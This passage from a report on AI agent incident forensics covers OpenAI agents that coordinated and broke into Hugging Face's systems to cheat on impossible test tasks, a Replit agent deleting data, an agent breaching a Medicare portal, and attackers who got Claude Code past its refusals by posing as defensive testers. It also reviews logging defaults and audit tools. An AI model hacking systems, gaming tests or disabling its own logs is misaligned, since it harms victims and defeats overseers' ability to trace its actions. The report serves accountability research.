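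The researchers could not check everything by hand. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. At a million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would have taken 65,000 hours to read, or more than 30 years of full-time work, and many were several times longer. The researchers read many messages and some transcript excerpts themselves, but their AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers had to accept much of this work without verifying it.

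A practical improvement would be to plant known events in a copy of the evidence and count how many the AI analysts find. The researchers did something similar when they compared estimated times with known ones, and those results are easier to trust than the anecdotes.

### What an outsider could check

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, in visits of two days each. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI. Few victims of an agent incident could afford an analysis on that scale, and this one depended on credits from the company under investigation.

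OpenAI also set the scope. The review covered 26 June to 13 July and seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It left out the 19 July break-in, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, and whether the planned fixes would help. These exclusions cover most of the questions whose answers could have hurt OpenAI most, though they are understandable in a six-day review.

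Beyond the general terms of the review, OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. It withheld details of how it had trained the main model and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, although they stand by their conclusions.

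They could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This precaution was sensible, but it prevented the experiments that could test a stated motive. OpenAI moved the model into restricted storage, so it could still allow such tests under supervision.

The table divides the causal chain into six links and grades each on the proposed verifiability scale, from 0 to 4.

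| Link | Established? | Best evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating and improvised communication | Partly | OpenAI's review of its own training runs | 0 |
| OpenAI resumed testing after two alerts | Yes | OpenAI's admission | 0 |
| Agents received impossible tasks | Yes | Transcripts, and an estimate by the benchmark's creators | 1 |
| Agents found one another and coordinated | Yes | Transcripts and the message board, both from OpenAI | 1 |
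| Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Yes | Matching records from both companies | Between 2 and 3 |
| Agents attacked in order to cheat on the test | Partly | Recorded reasoning, with two readings of the motive | 1 |

OpenAI found that the behaviour became more common or more severe during training, but did not report an experiment that removed the suspected cause, so the training link is only partly established. On a strict reading, the causal chain is still incomplete, and 38 days is a minimum for time-to-causal-chain.

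The individual rows are more informative than the two summary figures. Four of six links is 67 percent, the same share as in the public account of the Replit deletion, although investigators know far more about this incident. The percentage depends on how finely the chain is divided, so it is a poor basis for comparing incidents. The overall verifiability level is 0 because the weakest links determine it, which is misleading here because an outsider has good reason to believe the central claim that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

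### Was it a good precedent?

Early criticism of OpenAI focused on how little it had published. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted OpenAI's brief summary with Hugging Face's 23-page account. The criticism was fair on 29 July, when OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had explained less than Hugging Face. OpenAI's 38-page report of 26 August answered much of it, but does not explain why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

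Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent because OpenAI let them in while its own investigation was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions openly and raised the limits on their use of its models. It also invited them back twice when they reported gaps in the data. The repeat invitations are the most persuasive reason, because a company that wanted only a favourable review could have stopped after the second visit. By then the researchers had data on about 30 percent of the relevant activity and were prepared to publish with a warning that it was incomplete.

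A weakness of this arrangement as a model for other incidents is that every part of it depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

Some evidence lay outside both companies' control. In September, staff of a startup called Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June, and began looking for other traces. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, reports that they and several colleagues found fragments of the agents' programs stored in public web links. The group reassembled more than 80,000 programs without access to either company's systems. Hugging Face confirmed that the programs matched material from its own investigation.

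This is an independent record, which the transcripts from OpenAI could not provide, but it contains only what the agents happened to store in the links. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such links but did not know about this collection, which had stayed public for more than two months and contained access keys and other sensitive data. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July and described the programs as duplicates of ones it already had, so the practical harm may have been small. But the discovery changed what was known about how long outsiders could have read the stolen data. If that counts as a material correction of scope, Hugging Face's reconstruction took at least 70 days, from the cut-off on 13 July to 21 September, when the group told it about the links.

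## Do current tools meet such targets?

Outside researchers could read more than a thousand transcripts of the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI had kept them. Most companies use a harness that somebody else wrote, and after an incident they have only the records its settings saved. In most of the products described below, the default settings don't save the model's full input, which is often the record an investigator needs most.

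### What the common standard records

Many monitoring tools exchange data in formats from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for the data that software reports about its own operation. The basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named fields. Each model call or tool call produces a span, and the linked spans of one run form a trace.

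Under the April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in. This is sensible because the text is large, it often contains personal data, and a company may want fewer people to read it than can read ordinary performance data. For a tool call, a default span can include the tool's name, an identifier and the type of any error, but the arguments and result also require opting in. If Replit's agent had produced a trace with these defaults, it would probably have shown that the agent used a command-line tool at a certain time, but it would not have contained the command.

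Configuration is better covered. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name and version, the model that generated the response, the sampling settings and the random seed, which all help an engineer rerun a step. But the system prompt and the list of available tools are again optional, so a default trace could identify version 1.4 of an agent without preserving its instructions.

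Neither set of conventions has a field for who authorized an action. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a vendor's newsletter, argues that the conventions suit a developer looking for bugs much better than an auditor. A span has no place to record whether a policy permitted a tool call, whether a person approved it, or who delegated the task. Vendors have a commercial interest in pointing out gaps they can fill, but this one is easy to confirm from the list of fields.

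A company that opts in can put the full text in the spans, or store it separately and put only a reference in the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for busy or sensitive live systems, because the company can then restrict access to the text. Operators of busy services often keep only some of their traces, and a company that keeps one in ten at random has a 90 percent chance of losing the trace of a one-off incident. Separate storage can still preserve the text, because under the conventions, software that supports separate uploads should make them even when it discards the trace. However, OpenTelemetry had not yet settled on a common way to record the references, so an investigator may have to learn a different arrangement for each product.

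The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a new repository. Wang (2026), in a post on a vendor's blog titled *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that this repository had no official release as of 21 August. A customer who writes "must support OpenTelemetry" into a contract would therefore not get a stable format, and would not get any prompt text by default.

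### What products keep by default

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can export its activity in OpenTelemetry's format, but someone must first turn the export on. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the export by default includes the length of each prompt and response but not the text, and it omits the arguments of tool calls. Separate settings add the text and the arguments.

The export partly covers authority. For each tool call, it records whether the software allowed the call and whether that decision came from a settings file, an automatic rule or the user. An investigator could therefore tell whether a person approved a deletion or a setting allowed it. Claude Code has no service account of its own, so the export attributes every action to the developer who started the session. But if the company connects through a plain access key or another cloud provider, the developer's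 identity is usually missing unless the company adds it.

Claude Code also keeps transcripts on the developer's computer and deletes them after 30 days by default. The clean-up runs in the background while somebody is using the program, so opening Claude Code to investigate a six-week-old incident could erase its transcript. Copying the transcript folder first prevents this. If an organization exports events, it also receives an event after each clean-up with the number of transcripts deleted, which helps investigators distinguish evidence that has expired from evidence that never existed.

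Anthropic also makes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* states that Cowork exports nothing until an administrator sets a destination. Sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app export only metadata, even if the administrator turns on every setting, so a company would have no exported content from an agent that an employee started from a phone.

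Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that companies use to call models from many developers. Its log of model calls is off by default, as AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains. When turned on, the log stores the full request and response, the time, the model and the account role that made the call. It covers only one of the service's endpoints (the addresses that software connects to). If an engineer moves an agent to another endpoint, the log stops recording that agent's calls, even though logging is still on.

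OpenAI made the opposite choice for its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* describes tracing that is on by default on servers and covers each model call, tool calls with their outputs, transfers between agents, and guardrails. The kit's code on GitHub (2025) also includes sensitive data in traces unless the developer turns that setting off. This default is much better for an investigator, but it reduces the privacy of a customer whose medical letter ends up in a trace.

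| Tool | Kept by default | Kept if someone changes the settings | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Names, versions, times, errors | Model inputs and outputs; tool arguments and results | Who authorized the action |
| Claude Code | Local transcripts for 30 days; no export | Model inputs, commands, what allowed each call | Claude's extended reasoning |
| Claude Cowork | No export | Tool inputs, in desktop sessions | Exported content from web and mobile sessions |
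| Amazon Bedrock's log | Nothing | Model inputs and outputs, calling role | Calls through some endpoints; who approved a tool call |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Model calls, tool calls and outputs, transfers, guardrails | Less, if the developer opts out | Who granted the agent its permissions |

All of these tools can record what an agent's tool returned, but not everything it did. If a command returns "done" after deleting 1,206 records, the trace contains "done" but not the number of records deleted. Investigators have to get that number from the database's log or a backup.

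### How much the settings could fix

The most serious gap in OpenClaw's files was that they lacked the model's full input at each step. Claude Code and Bedrock can both save that input, but only if someone configures them to do so before the incident. An engineer could then look up the step before a deletion and see whether a freeze order was still in the input, which is the information missing in the Replit case.

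Turning on a logging setting may not be enough, because the logs have size limits. Claude Code can include the full request to the model in its export, but by default it cuts each request off at 60 kilobytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes, so 85 percent of it would be missing. A different value for the same setting writes the complete requests to files. Bedrock's log entries hold up to 100 kilobytes, or roughly 25,000 tokens, and anything larger goes to a separate storage location that the customer has to set up. Short test runs would fit within both limits, so a company might discover the problem only when it investigates a long run. An engineer can check for missing data by reading back the logs of the week's longest run.

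Claude Code always removes Claude's extended reasoning from the saved requests and responses, even when the organization has turned on everything else, so an investigator would still have to test the agent's reason for a step by rerunning it.

These logs also differ in how far an outsider can trust them. Amazon, not the harness, writes Bedrock's log, so if the harness misreported its requests, its records would not match the log. But the log has to go to the customer's own Amazon account, where the customer may be able to delete it. This makes it a good check on the agent and the harness, but not independent evidence against the company that runs them. A company could fix this by regularly sending a hash of the log to an outsider.

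Administrators can lock the destination of Claude Code's log export so developers cannot redirect it. But unless administrators also lock the choice of exporter, a developer can switch the log off in their own settings. An agent with permission to edit those settings could presumably do the same.

### Recording every tool call

Nian and colleagues tested whether keeping a record that covers authority would slow an agent down. Their program, Aegis, sits between the model's request and the tool. It checks each call against the organization's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. It writes a signed, hash-chained entry with the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision.

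Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so this delay is less than 1 percent of even a fast response. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent) and blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers had selected. Its record captured the agent that made a call more reliably than the people and agents that had passed the task along, which left a gap at the start of the chain.

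The delay is too small to be a good reason for not keeping such a record. The experiment didn't test whether investigators could explain an incident from Aegis's entries. Nian and colleagues also built the tools used in all of their experiments, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen the case.

They also cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that found 617 security weaknesses, 44 percent of them critical. This is weak evidence about the projects' logs, because a tool that accepts unchecked input from a model may still keep an excellent record of what it did with that input.

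### Recovering an incident without logs

Logs can be missing, for example after someone pastes several agents' work into one report. Nian and colleagues describe a method somewhat like a watermark, called implicit execution tracing. While each agent writes, the software slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can later slide a window along the text, score each part against each key, and mark where the best-scoring agent changes.

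In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the correct agent. The recovered segments overlapped the true ones by 81 to 84 percent, measured as the text in both divided by the text in either. For example, if an agent wrote words 11 to 110 and the method assigned it words 1 to 100, the overlap is 90 of 110 words, or 82 percent.

The results were much worse when the researchers stripped all identifying information. Attribution to the right agent fell to between 21 and 24 percent, compared with 0 to 4 percent for other methods. A random guess among four to six equally active agents would be right 17 to 25 percent of the time, though Nian and colleagues call their result non-trivial. The other methods did worse than chance, which suggests the measure is stricter than a simple share of correct guesses. Even so, an investigator shouldn't blame a particular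 agent on this evidence.

The method can show who wrote a passage and the order of the passages, but not which tools the agents called or whether anyone had approved the calls. It also has to be set up in advance, because the signal is added while the agents are writing. It could not have helped with the Replit deletion, where the question was why one known agent ran a command. No one has tested it against an agent or attacker trying to remove the signal. For now, it might supplement logs in disputes over multi-agent documents, but it is a poor reason to keep fewer of them.

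### AI systems as investigators

Even when logs are complete, someone has to read them. At Amazon, the team behind the coding service Kiro gives much of this work to an agent. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, when a model's responses began stalling midway. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later and linked each claim to the query behind it. The engineer on call only had to read the diagnosis and decide what to do.

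This is impressive, especially at an hour when nobody might otherwise have started investigating. But the diagnosis did not establish whether the cause was a software bug or a problem with adding capacity. Under this report's definition, it was a useful first account, and the time to reconstruct the full causal chain would still be counted. Amazon also sells Kiro, and the team may have picked a case that went well.

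In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) is more cautious. Palcuie considers models superhuman at observing logs and traces, but finds they still struggle to tell causation from correlation when looking for a root cause. The warning is more credible because Anthropic has an interest in praising its models.

The two accounts are compatible, as another of Somarouthu's examples shows. In a separate outage, the agent matched each error to the part of the system that had handled the request and found that two isolated groups of servers produced 96.5 percent of the errors. This is a correlation, but a strong one, because there were many errors to compare and the other groups had none. The agent hypothesized that the limits on those two groups were uneven, and it could check this against the live configuration. The check exposed a bug in another system.

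An investigator of an agent's choice rarely has this advantage. There may be only one deletion, with no others to compare it with. The cause may be a sentence missing from the model's input, which wouldn't trigger an alarm. Rerunning the step can provide a comparison, but only if the organization has kept the input and can still use the model. Explaining an agent's choice is therefore harder than diagnosing an outage, and a team's speed at diagnosing an outage is weak evidence of how quickly it could explain a deletion.

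The test results reported earlier fit this view. Meta's Diviner and the method from Deng and colleagues each found the exact cause or faulty step in only about half of natural failures. The AI judges that Shen and colleagues tested mostly attributed failures to steps that had not lowered the chance of success, which is close to the mistake Palcuie describes. An organization should use AI to find the relevant records and list possible causes, then test those causes separately.

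An AI investigator should also have limited access. In Somarouthu's system, 96.9 percent of tool calls only read data, and the agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, which protects evidence as well as customers. But the agent also corrects documentation that has misled it. After an agent incident, that documentation may be evidence, so someone should save the old version before the agent changes it.

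### Three other incidents on the same clock

The dates of real incidents show how much of the delay comes before anyone starts investigating. The Replit deletion is the simplest case because the user was watching.

| Incident | Harmful act | Detection | Notice to those affected | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | July 2025 | By 18 July, by the user | The user found it himself | No full account |
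| Espionage with Claude Code | Start unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Within the following ten days or so | 13 November 2025 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | Unknown | September 2026 | Unknown |

In the second case, people directed the attack. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about thirty organizations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was helping a security company with defensive tests. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. It published the report about two months after detecting the attack.

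Ten days is fast, but Anthropic had an advantage over most organizations because it provides the model and could examine what the attackers had asked it to do. Its public report does not include the transcripts, so outsiders have to take the explanation on trust, and the account is at level 0 on the proposed verifiability scale.

The third case was much slower. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, a gap of 63 to 121 days depending on the exact dates. It is unclear whether OpenAI took too long to report the breach, because legal deadlines usually run from awareness and the date of detection is unknown. The government could not begin its investigation until it was notified, and by then any log kept for only 30 days would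 no longer have covered the day of the breach.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Medicare incident with a browser that had a saved sign-in. Five current models used it to enter the restricted part of the portal in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. This is strong evidence that a saved sign-in can lead an agent into areas it should not enter, but it doesn't show what happened in June, which would require OpenAI's transcript. It also suggests a difficulty for the owner of such a portal, whose log might show only that a legitimate user had signed in.

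These cases don't allow a fair ranking of companies because the Replit user was present, Anthropic chose when to publish, and the public knows little about the Medicare case. Publishing the dates of the act, detection, notice and explanation for every incident would take a company very little effort and make later comparisons much better.

### The answer for each target

The table compares the proposed targets with the incidents and tests described so far. "Laboratory only" means that researchers have met the target under controlled conditions, but no organization has clearly met it in a real incident.

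| Target | Answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours: which agent acted and the apparent harm | Met in some incidents | Replit; OpenAI mostly met it after its alert of 19 July |
| 72 hours: the harmful calls, the credentials and the victims | Not clearly met | In the Replit case, the command is known only from the agent's confession |
| 15 days: the sequence of events | Not clearly met | OpenAI published after 17 days; Anthropic reports mapping the espionage in ten |
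| One month: why the agent acted and which safeguards failed | Laboratory only | Wang and colleagues found causes by editing inputs; no real case has a tested motive |
| 50, 80 and 100 percent of true links found | No evidence | No published score for an organization's own investigators on a planted agent incident |
| Verifiability level 1: exported records | Met | OpenAI gave outside researchers its transcripts |
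| Level 2: a matching root held by a witness | Laboratory only | Agent Flight Recorder |
| Level 3: a witness's own record of the actions | Laboratory only, with a partial exception | Dai and colleagues' ledger; matching records of the entry into Hugging Face |

Many organizations could probably meet the 72-hour target now. It requires a record of each tool call's arguments and the identity behind the call, and several current products will save both if someone changes the settings. Some companies may already meet the target without publishing their results, in which case the table would not include them.

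The one-month target is much harder to meet because, besides better logging, the organization has to rerun the step on the original model, which OpenAI locked away after the Hugging Face intrusion. Techniques for meeting the verifiability levels exist but are rarely used. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records against undetected changes.
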